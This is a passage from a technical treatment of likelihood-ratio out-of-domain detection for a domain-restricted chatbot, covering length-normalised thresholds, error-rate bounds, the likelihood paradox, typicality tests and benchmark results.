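So far we have assumed that a text's score is exactly its drift times its length. Real scores vary around that value, and the amount of variation determines how far above the in-domain average the decision boundary must be.

With independent tokens, each with a standard deviation of σ bits, the spread is σ√N. If total scores are also approximately normal, then to reject the same share α of in-domain texts at every length the detector needs the boundary

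b(N) = N × (in-domain drift) + z · σ√N

where z is the number of standard deviations that a normal variable exceeds with probability α. For 5% false rejections z is 1.645. With an in-domain drift of 1 bit and σ = 3 bits, the boundary is N + 4.93√N.

An out-of-domain text has an average score of 3.32N, and with the same spread the share that the detector misses is

Φ( 1.645 − 0.774√N )

where Φ(u) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below u, and 0.774 is the gap between the drifts divided by σ. The table compares this boundary with k = 2.

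| Tokens N | Boundary for 5% false rejections (bits) | Misses | Boundary 2N (bits) | False rejections | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16.0 | 47% | 10 | 23% | 16% |
| 20 | 42.1 | 3.5% | 40 | 6.8% | 2.4% |
| 100 | 149 | almost none | 200 | 0.04% | 0.0005% |

At 5 tokens, holding false rejections at 5% puts the boundary at 3.2 bits per token. This is nearly the out-of-domain average, so the detector misses almost half of out-of-domain texts. At 100 tokens, the boundary falls to 1.49 bits per token, and the detector misses almost none. A threshold of 2N bits for a text of N tokens crosses this square-root boundary at about 24 tokens. It rejects more than 5% of in-domain texts below that length and less than 5% above it. A fixed threshold of 10 bits matches 2N at 5 tokens, but it rejects 77% of in-domain texts at 20 tokens and 99.9% at 100.

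Which of the growing boundaries is better depends on the goal. A provider that promises users a constant rate of wrongful refusals needs the square-root term. If the goal is only to make both kinds of error rare in long texts, any line with a slope strictly between the two drifts works.

The formula also gives a minimum length, which Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, derived for detectors of AI-generated text whose score is an average over tokens. In the notation used here, a detector with a false rejection rate α and a miss rate β needs at least

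N = (1/ρ) · [ (z_α σ_in + z_β σ_out) / (out-of-domain drift − in-domain drift) ]²

tokens. The factor ρ, between 0 and 1, allows for dependence between tokens by converting the text's length into an effective number of independent tokens. With independent tokens, catching 80% of out-of-domain texts at 5% false rejections takes 11 tokens in the example above. With ρ = 0.54, the value in Janga and Zhan's simulations, it takes 20. Halving the gap between the drifts quadruples the required length, and no choice of threshold can compensate for that.

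All this assumes that every text in a class has the same drift. If the drift varies between in-domain texts with standard deviation τ, the boundary for a constant false rejection rate approaches a straight line whose slope is the drift plus zτ. In the example, τ = 0.2 bits gives a slope of 1.33 bits per token.

This kind of variation also sets minimum error rates, because a text whose drift is on the wrong side of the boundary stays there however long it gets. If τ is 0.5 bits in both classes and k = 2, about 2.3% of in-domain texts have a drift above the boundary and about 0.4% of out-of-domain texts have a drift below it.

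### How quickly the errors can fall

The Chernoff-Stein lemma gives the best possible rate of improvement with length. Fix the false rejection rate at any level strictly between 0 and 1, and let the miss rate be the smallest that any test can achieve. For N independent tokens from known distributions,

−(1/N) · log₂ (miss rate) → D(Q‖P)

so the miss rate falls roughly as 2 to the power −N · D(Q‖P). *Asymptotic Estimates in Information Theory with Non-Vanishing Error Probabilities* (2015) derives the lemma as a corollary of more precise results by Volker Strassen.

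When both models are perfect, the exponent of the miss rate is the size of the in-domain drift. In-domain texts score about −N · D(Q‖P), so a detector that rejects few of them must accept scores near that value and below. A text that scores −s bits is 2⁻ˢ times as probable under P as under Q. The accepted texts have a total probability of at most 1 under Q, so their total probability under P, which is the miss rate, is at most about 2 to the power −N · D(Q‖P).

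In the toy case D(Q‖P) is 0.60 bits, so ten more tokens eventually divide the miss rate by about 62. If the detector holds the miss rate fixed instead, the other divergence, D(P‖Q), sets how fast the false rejection rate falls. It is 0.46 bits, so ten more tokens eventually divide the false rejection rate by about 24.

The lemma describes a limit and can be badly wrong at ordinary lengths. Lungu and Kontoyiannis (2024), in *Finite-sample expansions for the optimal error probability in asymmetric binary hypothesis testing*, set out Strassen's refinement, which in bits and in the letters used here is

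log₂ (miss rate) ≈ −N · D(Q‖P) + zσ√N − ½ log₂ N

up to a bounded error. The new middle term is the same zσ√N that raised the boundary. For 100 tokens of the toy case and 5% false rejections, the lemma alone suggests a miss rate of 2⁻⁶⁰ and the refinement suggests 2⁻⁴⁰. The exact value, from the binomial distribution, is about 2⁻⁴³. The lemma's estimate is too small by a factor of more than 100,000.

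The refinement also fails when the fixed error rate is very small. Lungu and Kontoyiannis give the example of using 50 tosses to tell a coin that lands heads 60% of the time from one that lands heads 25% of the time. With one error rate held at 0.00006, the lowest achievable value of the other is 0.098. The lemma's estimate is one in a million, and Strassen's formula gives 84.2, which is impossible for a probability. Their own approximation, which treats both error rates as falling exponentially, gives 0.083. A boundary kN with a slope strictly between the drifts belongs in that regime, because both error rates then fall exponentially as the number of independent tokens grows.

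For text, the Chernoff-Stein lemma is best read as an upper bound on detector performance. *The Generalized Chernoff-Stein Lemma, Applications and Examples* (2025) extends it to correlated variables, which removes one obstacle, since tokens are far from independent. The true distributions are still unknown, and no detector built from estimates of them can have a better error exponent than the optimal test.

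### Length normalisation on real text

Moore and Lewis (2010), in *Intelligent Selection of Language Model Training Data*, measured the effect of length while working on a different task. They wanted sentences from a large news archive that resembled the proceedings of the European Parliament, to use as extra training data. They trained two 4-gram models, which predict each word from the three before it, one on the proceedings and one on a news sample of similar size. They scored every sentence in the archive by its per-word cross-entropy under the parliamentary model minus that under the news model, and kept the lowest-scoring sentences. This difference is the length-normalised ratio, with the same sign as here.

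In a sample of 1,000 sentences, the total log-likelihood ratio had a correlation of 0.92 with sentence length (−0.92 in Moore and Lewis's convention, which puts the in-domain model in the numerator), while the per-word difference had a correlation of 0.04. Choosing sentences by the total would have favoured very short ones, and when Moore and Lewis tried it, it was not significantly better than choosing at random. A model trained on less than 7% of the archive, chosen by the per-word difference, had a perplexity of 101 on held-out parliamentary text, compared with 135 for a model trained on the whole archive. *Cynical Selection of Language Model Training Data* (2017) treated per-word selection as the standard method to improve on.

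A correlation of 0.92 is expected if the out-of-domain drift is positive, since most of the archive was nothing like a parliamentary debate, but it doesn't determine the sign of the in-domain drift. The value of 0.04 shows that averaging removed the linear trend in the score, but the scores of short sentences could still have been far more scattered than those of long ones. Moore and Lewis also chose their cut-off for the quality of the model it produced, not to classify sentences correctly.

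Emde and colleagues provide the evidence closest to a working detector. They plot generated medical and non-medical replies, which a fixed threshold could separate once each reply's log-likelihood ratio is divided by its length. The plot covers one pair of models and one pair of datasets, and it does not measure how many more errors a fixed threshold on the total log-likelihood ratio would have made.

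They did measure error rates on reference answers, where the best cut-off, 5.35 bits per token, rejected 99% of non-medical answers and 1% of medical ones. They chose the cut-off using these same answers, so it would probably do slightly worse on new ones. Many answers in both groups were 15 to 38 tokens long, and over that range the corresponding boundary on the total score rises from 80 to 203 bits.

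Direct comparisons of scores with and without length normalisation come from related problems. *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (2020) tests this on speech recognition and English-to-German translation, using ensembles, which are groups of models whose disagreement is used to measure uncertainty. Normalisation improved the detection of errors and out-of-distribution inputs in every case except French sentences given to the English-German system, where omitting it brought a large improvement. This is probably because the system copied most French words unchanged, and the models disagreed strongly only when a word failed to copy. Longer sentences have more chances of such a failure, and averaging over the sentence dilutes its effect on the score.

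The same could happen with a likelihood ratio. If 5 tokens in a 100-token medical reply contribute 20 bits each and the rest contribute 1 bit each, the reply averages 1.95 bits per token and is accepted under a boundary of k = 2. Taking the maximum over tokens would detect those five, but it is also sensitive to a single rare drug name. *Rainproof* (2022) adapted standard out-of-distribution scores to generated text by averaging them over the sequence, after trials with the minimum, maximum and standard deviation gave no interesting results.

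### Choosing a boundary in practice

Per-token averaging with a constant k is the cheapest option, since it has one parameter to set. Its weakness is short text. If the average in-domain score per token stays the same at all lengths, a threshold set for a false rejection rate α at N₀ tokens has, by Janga and Zhan's formula, a rate at N tokens of

1 − Φ( z · √(N/N₀) )

A threshold set to reject 1% of in-domain texts at one length rejects 5% at half that length and 12% at a quarter of it. In the noisy example, a threshold set to reject 5% at 100 tokens rejects 23% at 20 tokens and 36% at 5 tokens.

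Janga and Zhan tested this on detectors of machine-written text, where a false positive is a human text flagged as machine-written. One detector, Binoculars, compares the perplexities of two models and is the closest to a likelihood ratio. With its threshold set for a 5% false positive rate at 200 tokens, it flagged 29.4% of human texts at 10 tokens. A detector that used a single model's log-likelihood flagged only 1.0%. The average log-likelihood per token of human text fell from −3.46 at 200 tokens to −5.48 at 10, presumably because a model with little context predicts poorly. This moved short human texts away from the threshold, but the detector missed more machine-written text. The average Binoculars score of human text was the same at every length, which suggests that comparing two models can cancel much of the effect of missing context.

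Averaging also has a theoretical drawback. *MARS* (2024) notes that length-normalised probabilities do not form a probability distribution, because they need not sum to 1 over all texts. Arguments that rely on that sum, such as the 0.1% bound for a 10-bit threshold, must therefore use the total score.

An affine boundary, a + kN, adds a constant for the opening tokens. In the earlier case of a fixed 8 extra bits and an in-domain drift of 1 bit per token, a 3-token in-domain text scores 11 bits. The boundary 2N is 6 bits and rejects the text, while 8 + 2N is 14 bits and accepts it. However, the constant is a second parameter that must be estimated from short texts, whose scores are the noisiest. A constant that suits questions typed by patients may also not suit excerpts from the middle of a document.

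Emde and colleagues suggest learning the boundary as a polynomial in N in future work. A polynomial can follow a curved boundary within the range of lengths it was fitted to but can be badly wrong outside that range. For example, a quadratic through the three boundary values for 5% false rejections in the table above peaks at about 221 tokens and then falls. At 250 tokens it puts the boundary at 207 bits, while the average in-domain text scores 250 bits, so the detector would reject about four in five in-domain texts. A boundary with terms in N and √N follows from the noise model and keeps rising with N if both coefficients are positive.

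Calibration within length bands requires no assumption about the shape of the boundary. Each band has a held-out sample of m in-domain texts. When a new text arrives, the detector counts how many texts in its band's sample score at least as high, adds 1, and divides by m + 1. It rejects the text if the result is at most α. If a new in-domain text is exchangeable with the sample, meaning that the order of the texts carries no information, its score is equally likely to take any rank among the m + 1 scores. The false rejection rate is then at most α, averaged over possible samples, whether or not the scores are normal. A band needs at least 19 texts before the detector can reject anything at α = 5%, and 99 texts at 1%.

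Janga and Zhan credit this kind of banded calibration to earlier work by Zhu and colleagues. In their test, they calibrated all three detectors separately at each of six lengths from 10 to 200 tokens. The average false positive rate over 300 random splits of the data stayed between 4.93% and 5.02% for every detector, though individual splits varied by about 1.7 percentage points either way. A single band from 10 to 100 tokens was too wide, because Binoculars flagged 10.6% of human texts at 10 tokens and 1.4% at 100.

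Narrow bands need more data, and they create edges where one extra token can change the decision. They also control the false rejection rate only for the mixture of texts in the sample. At 50 tokens, the log-likelihood detector flagged 13.2% of human texts from Wikipedia and 0.8% of those from a news collection, although the pooled rate was close to 5%. If a medical detector were calibrated on research abstracts and patients' questions together, its false rejection rates for the two could differ just as much.

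Calibration also cannot make up for the lack of evidence in a short text. At a false positive rate near 5%, Binoculars detected 10.5% of machine-written texts at 10 tokens and 59.1% at 200. Janga and Zhan therefore let the detector abstain on every text in a length band when its estimated detection rate for that band is too low. When they required a detection rate of 80%, all three detectors abstained at every length tested.

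## What theory says a likelihood cannot tell

Calibrating a detector by text length controls how many medical texts it wrongly rejects. The number of non-medical texts it detects depends on what those texts are like, and the in-domain model's training data contain no examples of them.

The oldest approach to this difficulty uses only a model of the training data, without a general model. In *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1994), Bishop proposed treating an input as novel when this model gives it a low probability density. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) describes how the user can set the density threshold so that a chosen share of the training distribution, such as 95%, lies above it.

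### A likelihood threshold is a ratio test

Bishop also described the task as a choice between two distributions, one for familiar inputs and one for novel ones. Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, report that he suggested a constant for the second, to express the idea that novel inputs could be almost anywhere. For text of a given length, a constant means a uniform distribution. With a vocabulary of V tokens, it gives every text of N tokens the probability V⁻ᴺ, so

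score(x) = log₂ [ V⁻ᴺ / q(x) ] = −log₂ q(x) − N · log₂ V

The last term is the same for all texts of the same length, so ranking such texts by this score is the same as ranking them by how improbable they are under the in-domain model. That ranking put the methotrexate sentence above the tax sentence.

When text lengths vary, a boundary of kN on this score is a threshold on perplexity. A fixed threshold on q(x) would reject every sufficiently long text, because the probability of a whole text generally shrinks with each token. In *AP-OOD*, Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) still define an out-of-distribution text as one whose in-domain probability is below a fixed value, although their detector computes its score from a language model's internal vectors.

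### The likelihood paradox

Bishop's proposal seemed safe as long as the model of the training data was good. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested it on image models in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* They trained one model, Glow, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, and gave it photographs of house numbers from SVHN. Glow is a normalizing flow, which computes an image's density by converting the image into random noise through a series of reversible steps.

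The model assigned new CIFAR-10 images an average of 3.464 bits per dimension and the house numbers only 2.389. Each dimension is one colour value of one pixel, and fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. An image has 3,072 dimensions, so the average house number took about 3,300 fewer bits than the average image of the kind the model had trained on. A model trained on pictures of clothing likewise gave handwritten digits a higher likelihood than clothing, at 1.833 bits per dimension against 2.958.

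Histograms showed that the whole distribution of likelihoods had shifted, so a few outliers could not explain the result. The effect appeared throughout training, so stopping early would not have prevented it. It also appeared in two other kinds of model, including PixelCNN, which predicts an image one value at a time, much as a language model predicts tokens. But it did not appear when the datasets were swapped, since a model trained on house numbers gave CIFAR-10 images a lower likelihood. Language models can also give out-of-domain text a higher likelihood than in-domain text, as the benchmark experiments show.

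Zhang and Wischik argue that this result, which later papers called a paradox, is ordinary probability, and they illustrate it without a neural network. Suppose the training data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the model is perfect. Data from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1 then have an average log-density 0.71 bits higher than the training data, because they lie close to the peak. Across 3,072 independent dimensions, the difference adds up to about 2,200 bits. Nalisnick and colleagues had already given a similar explanation for their image results, since the house-number images have roughly the same mean as CIFAR-10 and a smaller variance.

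### The most probable text is not a typical one

The same thing happens with discrete tokens. Suppose a source emits "a" with probability 0.9 and "b" with probability 0.1, independently, and the in-domain model matches it exactly. The most probable 100-token text is all "a", with probability 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7 × 10⁻⁵. Any particular text with ten "b"s has probability of about 7.6 × 10⁻¹⁵.

Yet the source produces the all-"a" text only about once in 38,000 tries. The 17 trillion texts with exactly ten "b"s together make up 13% of its output, and those with between 5 and 15 "b"s make up 94%.

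A likelihood threshold that accepts any text must accept the all-"a" text, since no text is more probable. A ratio against a fair coin gives the same ranking because the fair coin is the uniform distribution over "a" and "b". The ratio can reject the all-"a" text only if the alternative model makes repetition likely. One such model starts with either token at random and then copies the previous token with probability 0.99. The table gives the scores in bits.

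| Text of 100 tokens | −log₂ of in-domain probability | Score against a fair coin | Score against the repeating source |
|---|---|---|---|
| All "a" | 15.2 | −84.8 | +12.8 |
| Ten separate "b"s, none at either end | 46.9 | −53.1 | −88.1 |
| Ten "b"s, then ninety "a"s | 46.9 | −53.1 | +37.8 |

With a boundary of 10 bits, the ratio against the repeating source rejects the all-"a" text and the text with all its "b"s at the start, but accepts the text with scattered "b"s. Every column uses the same in-domain model, so the differences between columns come entirely from the alternative.

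More tokens don't help a detector that uses the wrong alternative. If the alternative is a fair coin, the all-"a" text scores as more in-domain than the source's normal output, and each additional token widens that gap by an average of 0.32 bits.

### Testing for typicality

Information theory calls the texts that a source normally produces the typical set. A text x is in this set if −log₂ q(x), divided by the text's length, is within a small margin ε of the source's entropy per token. The a/b source has an entropy of 0.469 bits per token. A 100-token text with ten "b"s matches it exactly, and the all-"a" text, at 0.152 bits per token, is well below it.

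*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) turned this definition into a test that rejects inputs that are too probable as well as those that are too improbable. The test averages the negative log-likelihoods of a batch of M inputs and measures how far this average is from the average over the training data. The threshold is the 99th percentile of the same deviation across 50 batches of M inputs, drawn with replacement from held-out in-domain data.

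The results depended heavily on batch size. The table shows the percentage of out-of-distribution batches that the test rejected. NotMNIST contains images of letters, and MNIST contains images of handwritten digits. The test wrongly rejected at most 2% of in-domain batches with the Glow models below and 3% to 5% with PixelCNN.

| Model and training data | Test data | M = 2 | M = 10 | M = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
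| Glow, clothing | MNIST | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, clothing | NotMNIST | 8% | 69% | 100% |
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |
| PixelCNN, clothing | NotMNIST | 1% | 1% | 1% |

A chatbot has to judge each message separately, so M is 1. A long message still provides some averaging, because each token contributes to the mean. In the a/b example, the all-"a" text is 3.3 standard deviations from the average at 100 tokens. At 10 tokens it is about one standard deviation away, and the source produces it 35% of the time, so a test should not reject it.

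One long text is a poorer substitute for a batch of texts when documents vary in how predictable they are. Some medical texts are formulaic and easy to predict throughout, and others are full of rare terms. A batch averages over these differences, but a longer text only gives a more precise measurement of its own predictability.

In the last row of the table, PixelCNN gave the letters almost exactly the same distribution of likelihoods as clothing, so no batch size would let the test tell them apart. With a Glow model trained on celebrity faces, the average likelihood of CIFAR-10 images was even closer to the training average than that of new faces.

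For example, the typicality test accepts the text with all ten "b"s at the start, despite its bizarre order, because its probability equals that of any other text with ten "b"s. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2020) starts from the same gap between typical and high-density inputs but proposes a different test. The test converts training inputs into sequences that look like white noise and flags an input whose converted sequence does not. Such a test could detect that all the unlikely tokens are in one block, which the average does not show.

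Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) also object to the idea of typicality itself in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, because the typical set is one of many small sets that contain nearly all of the probability. In the a/b example, we can remove one text with ten "b"s from the typical set and add the all-"a" text. The new set is the same size and slightly more probable, yet under it the all-"a" text counts as normal and an ordinary text counts as an anomaly. The in-domain distribution alone doesn't favour either set. We find the all-"a" text suspicious because we think something else, such as a stuck key or a broken program, produces it more often than the source does, and that is a claim about the alternative.

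### Entropy or estimation error?

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021) explain the paradox in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* by splitting cross-entropy into entropy and divergence. Only the divergence measures how much a source differs from the domain, and a source with low entropy can get a high likelihood despite a large divergence. A source that emits only "a" has an entropy of zero and a divergence of 0.152 bits from the a/b model. The a/b source has a divergence of zero but an entropy of 0.469 bits, so its texts have a lower likelihood on average. This explanation fits the reversal seen with images, since house numbers on plain backgrounds are simpler than photographs of animals.

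They also show when out-of-domain texts that have a higher likelihood on average will have a higher likelihood in nearly every pair. Suppose the average log-likelihood of out-of-domain texts is μ bits higher than that of in-domain texts, and the difference between a random out-of-domain text and a random in-domain one has a standard deviation of σ bits. By Chebyshev's inequality, the out-of-domain text has the higher likelihood in at least a share 1 − σ²/μ² of pairs. For texts of N independent tokens, μ grows with N and σ with √N, so the wrong ranking becomes more certain as texts get longer.

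The entropy cancels in a likelihood ratio, as in the drift formula, and Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem suggest that this is why ratios work better. But cancellation isn't sufficient. The ratio against a fair coin also has no entropy term, and it still accepts the all-"a" text, because the fair coin's divergence from an all-"a" source is a full bit per token. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem add the condition that the general model should fit out-of-domain data about as well as in-domain data, or better, which a fair coin doesn't do for repetitive text.

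Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath instead attribute the high likelihoods to errors in the models. Nobody would expect to draw a house number from the CIFAR-10 distribution, however many samples they took, so a perfect model would give house numbers a probability of zero. They argue that even very small errors in the model can make detection fail.

They imagine a domain of a million equally likely items and an outside set of 10,000 items. A model moves 1% of its probability from the domain to the outside set, spread evenly. Each outside item then has a probability of 10⁻⁶, slightly more than the 0.99 × 10⁻⁶ of each domain item. The model's average log-likelihood on the domain falls by only 0.0145 bits, and 99% of what it generates still belongs to the domain. With an outside set of 100 items, moving 0.01% of the probability is enough to make each outside item more likely than each domain item.

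A general model can correct this kind of error. If it gives half of its probability to each set, an outside item scores log₂ (5 × 10⁻⁵ / 10⁻⁶) = 5.6 bits and a domain item about −1 bit. The outside set is small, so the in-domain model's mistake took little of its total probability. For the same reason, the general model gives each outside item a relatively high probability.

Other papers try to explain the errors. *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* finds that flows learn correlations between neighbouring pixels that aren't specific to the training images. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) gives the example of a bell curve fitted to data of a different shape. The curve peaks at zero, a value that is very unusual in the data.

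A better in-domain model should shrink the problem if estimation error is the cause, but even a perfect one won't if the cause is entropy. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem concede part of the case for estimation error. If house numbers never overlap with the in-domain images, a perfect model would give house numbers a log-likelihood of minus infinity, and real models don't. They also had not measured how much each term contributes, because entropy is hard to estimate in high dimensions.

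The assumption that in-domain and out-of-domain data never overlap is harder to defend for text. A patient can type almost anything, and an answer such as "10 million people every year" can belong to either class. Where the classes overlap, no method can separate them perfectly, and entropy can reverse the ranking even if the model has no errors. Language models also introduce errors, because they ordinarily give some probability to every possible token, including tokens that a doctor would never write.

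A more accurate model can make a worse detector. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath treated a trained Glow model as the true source and trained a second model on 40,000 samples from it. The second model fitted the source's samples less well than the source itself did (3.67 bits per dimension against 3.45). But it distinguished those samples from celebrity faces slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.98 against 0.96, because its errors lowered the likelihood of the faces more than that of the samples.

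### Changes of representation

Le Lan and Dinh also object to density thresholds, because density depends on how the data are represented. A probability density is an amount of probability per unit of length or volume, so it changes with the units. If we describe a value x by a new coordinate z = f(x), the density at that point is divided by the slope of f. Suppose x lies between 0 and 1 and has density 2x, so that 0.9 has nine times the density of 0.1. In terms of z = x², the density is 1 everywhere, so the same two observations are now equally "normal".

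A change of coordinates can make nearly any continuous distribution uniform, in any number of dimensions. A density threshold then treats every point alike, and a typicality test never rejects anything. Le Lan and Dinh also construct changes of coordinates that give each point any chosen density, and these can completely reverse the ranking. They conclude that a density identifies anomalies only given an assumption about which representation is the right one.

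The argument applies only to continuous inputs, not to the probability of a text. Text is discrete, so it has a probability rather than a density (probability per unit of volume), and reversibly re-encoding it doesn't change its probability under the source. Even for continuous inputs, a reversible transformation doesn't change the ratio of two densities, because it rescales both by the same factor, which cancels.

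A weaker version of the problem remains for text. A likelihood threshold implicitly compares the model with a uniform distribution, which can be defined over tokens or over characters. If "methotrexate" is one token in a vocabulary of 50,000, a uniform distribution over tokens gives it a probability of 2⁻¹⁵·⁶, while a uniform distribution over 27 characters gives its 12 letters a probability of 2⁻⁵⁷. The score of a text with many long drug names therefore depends on the choice of units. The full argument applies to detectors that fit a density to a language model's internal vectors, because those vectors are continuous.

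### No detector works against every alternative

The likelihood under the a/b source does not depend on the order of the letters. Moving every "b" to the front of each text from the source produces texts that look nothing like the originals but have the same in-domain probabilities. Any detector that uses only that probability, including the typicality test, therefore has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 at distinguishing the sorted texts from the originals. The likelihood ratio against the repeating source separates them almost perfectly.

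That ratio also misses some patterns, because it depends only on the number of "b"s and the number of times the token changes. A text with a "b" at every tenth position from the 5th to the 95th scores −88.1 bits, the same as a text with ten separate "b"s scattered at random.

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath prove that for any score computed from a single input, there are alternative distributions on which a detector using that score does no better than chance. They construct such a distribution by keeping the distribution of scores the same as in the domain and moving probability among inputs that share a score. The detector then rejects the same proportion of inputs from the alternative as from the domain, whatever the threshold.

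The proof requires that many inputs share a score. A language model rarely gives two texts exactly the same probability, but a computer stores scores with limited precision, and a 64-bit number can take at most 2⁶⁴ values. A domain with an entropy of 2 bits per token has about 2²⁰⁰ typical texts of 100 tokens, so many of them must share a score.

The result rules out a guarantee that a detector will catch all out-of-domain text, so anyone claiming that one score is better than another needs to state which out-of-domain texts it is supposed to catch. The result does not show that any particular detector fails on tax questions, and an alternative built to match a detector's scores may never occur in practice.

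More in-domain data would not remove the limit. Fang and colleagues studied this in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), using the theory of probably approximately correct learning. In that theory, a problem is learnable if some procedure, given enough training examples, gets close to the best available rule with high probability. Here the training examples are all in-domain, but errors count on both in-domain and out-of-domain data. They prove that the problem is not learnable in several settings, including when in-domain and out-of-domain data overlap.

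An example shows why overlap matters. Suppose half of all incoming texts are out-of-domain, and 1% of in-domain texts consist of the answer "10 million people every year". In one case, that answer never appears in out-of-domain texts, so the best rule accepts it. In another, half of all out-of-domain texts consist of it, so the best rule rejects it. The in-domain training data are the same in both cases, so any learner must treat the answer the same way in both and will be wrong in one, however much data it has.

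Fang and colleagues also give conditions under which learning is possible, by restricting the distributions that can occur and the rules the learner can choose from. These restrictions serve the same purpose as a general model, because both are assumptions about out-of-domain data.

### The proxy as a guess about what will arrive

Zhang and Wischik conclude that if every detector favours some alternatives over others, it is better to state the alternative explicitly, as an OOD proxy. They show that methods presented as separate fixes for the paradox are all likelihood ratios with different proxies.

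The damaged copies that Ren and colleagues used, for instance, reflect a guess that outside data will share the domain's background statistics but not its meaning. Another method uses a file compressor as the proxy and gives each input a probability proportional to 2 to the power −L(x), where L(x) is the number of bits needed to store it. This choice reflects a guess that novel inputs will be simple. It could detect the all-"a" text. A compressor that stored "100 times a" in 12 bits would give it a score of 15.2 − 12 = +3.2 bits, up to a constant. An ordinary text from the source needs at least 46.9 bits on average, so its average score would be zero or lower, up to the same constant.

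Some proxies are harder to recognise. A common detector for classifiers rejects an input when the classifier's predicted labels are too uncertain. Zhang and Wischik show that this too is a ratio test, whose proxy is the in-domain distribution with extra weight on inputs whose labels are uncertain. They know of no work on what data from such a proxy would look like.

With an explicit proxy, a score can also be turned into a probability. If a share α of incoming texts is out-of-domain and the proxy is correct, Bayes' rule gives

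probability of being out-of-domain = 1 / [ 1 + (1 − α) / (α · 2^score) ]

A text that scores 11 bits has a 95% probability of being out-of-domain if one text in a hundred is out-of-domain, and a 67% probability if one in a thousand is. Both figures are only as accurate as the proxy.

A poor guess at the proxy can make a ratio detector worse than chance. *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (2021) reports tests of ratio detectors trained on CIFAR-10 against the same house numbers at nine levels of brightness. Each detector used a proxy made by altering the training images in a different way. With blurred images as the proxy, the AUROC was 0.995 for the darkest house numbers and 0.312 for the brightest. With a proxy made by random perturbation, it was below 0.5 at every level.

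The best defence of the proxy view is that no option is neutral, since even a likelihood threshold uses a proxy. Zhang and colleagues use a pretrained language model as their proxy, which at least covers far more kinds of text than any designer could list.

The arithmetic of mixtures supports their choice. Suppose that the general model gives each text at least a share w of the probability that the text's true source P gives it, so that p(x) ≥ w · P(x). Then

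log₂ [ p(x) / q(x) ] ≥ log₂ [ P(x) / q(x) ] − log₂ (1/w)

The left side is the score, and the first term on the right is the score that a perfect model of the source would give. If tax advice makes up one millionth of what the general model covers, and the model represents that part perfectly, its score is at most 20 bits lower than the perfect model's, however long the text is. The perfect model's score might rise by 1 bit per token, in which case 20 more tokens would make up the loss. A broad proxy can therefore be nearly as good as a specialised one for long texts, and nobody has to know the source in advance, but for a ten-token question the 20-bit loss may exceed the total evidence.

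The objection is that unforeseen inputs matter most. A provider can anticipate tax questions and could train a classifier to recognise them. A detector is needed for inputs that nobody anticipated, and for these w may be tiny or the inequality may fail. The drift on a new source is still D(S‖q) − D(S‖p), but if both models predict the source badly, that difference could be positive or negative. The argument for pretrained models applies only to out-of-domain text that is meaningful language, so it doesn't cover the string of meaningless symbols that got past the medical chatbot's refusal, or the output of a faulty program.

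Zhang and Wischik do not establish how well a proxy works on data unlike itself. They note that real auxiliary images have made better proxies than altered copies of the training data, and they believe this is because the auxiliary images resemble the test data or overlap with its domains. If so, good test results partly reflect how well the designers anticipated the test data.

They also distinguish out-of-distribution detection from outlier detection, and consider low in-domain probability a reasonable criterion for the latter. A provider worried about unforeseen inputs could reject a text if either its ratio is high or its in-domain perplexity is extreme. The perplexity check would catch gibberish that both models predict badly. It would also reject the methotrexate sentence more often than the ratio alone, so the provider has to set the two thresholds together to keep total false rejections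 within its limit.

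## Benchmark experiments with likelihood ratios on text

Experiments can measure whether a general model is a good stand-in for outside text. Since 2019, researchers have tested two kinds of general model, small ones trained on damaged copies of the domain's own data and large pretrained ones. Most of their papers use the inverse ratio and reject low scores. This gives the same AUROC, so those figures need no conversion. Detectors that use the likelihood alone treat less probable text as more out-of-domain.

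### Background models trained on damaged sequences

The first of these tests used DNA. Ren and colleagues divided bacteria by date of discovery, so that the out-of-domain data would come from organisms unknown when the training data were collected. They used ten classes known before 2011 as the domain, 60 discovered between 2011 and 2016 to tune the detector, and 60 discovered later to test it. The in-domain model was an LSTM (long short-term memory network), an older type of neural network that reads a sequence one item at a time.

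The likelihood alone had an AUROC of 0.626. Dividing it by the likelihood under a background model trained on mutated sequences raised this to 0.732, and penalizing large weights in the background model raised it to 0.755. The best classifier-based detector reached 0.697. These figures are modest, since at 0.755 the detector still misranks about one in four pairs of in-domain and out-of-domain sequences. Bacteria that were genetically further from the ten known classes were easier to detect, with a correlation of 0.57 between distance and AUROC.

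Every sequence in this experiment was 250 letters long, so the total score and the length-normalised ratio rank the sequences identically, and the gain cannot come from correcting for length. The gain fits Ren and colleagues' explanation that the ratio removes the influence of the share of G and C, and in their plots the ratio hardly depends on that share.

Ren and colleagues also used the damaged data to train a classifier to tell real sequences from mutated ones. In theory this should give the same detector, because the log-odds of a perfect classifier equal the log-likelihood ratio plus a constant, but the classifier reached only 0.635 on DNA. The difference was far larger on images of clothing against handwritten digits, where the classifier scored 0.455 and the ratio scored 0.994. They suggest that a classifier learns features that reveal mutations but are of little use for anything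 else. If so, the ratio's advantage comes from how two imperfect models behave on data that neither has seen, which the Neyman-Pearson lemma does not cover.

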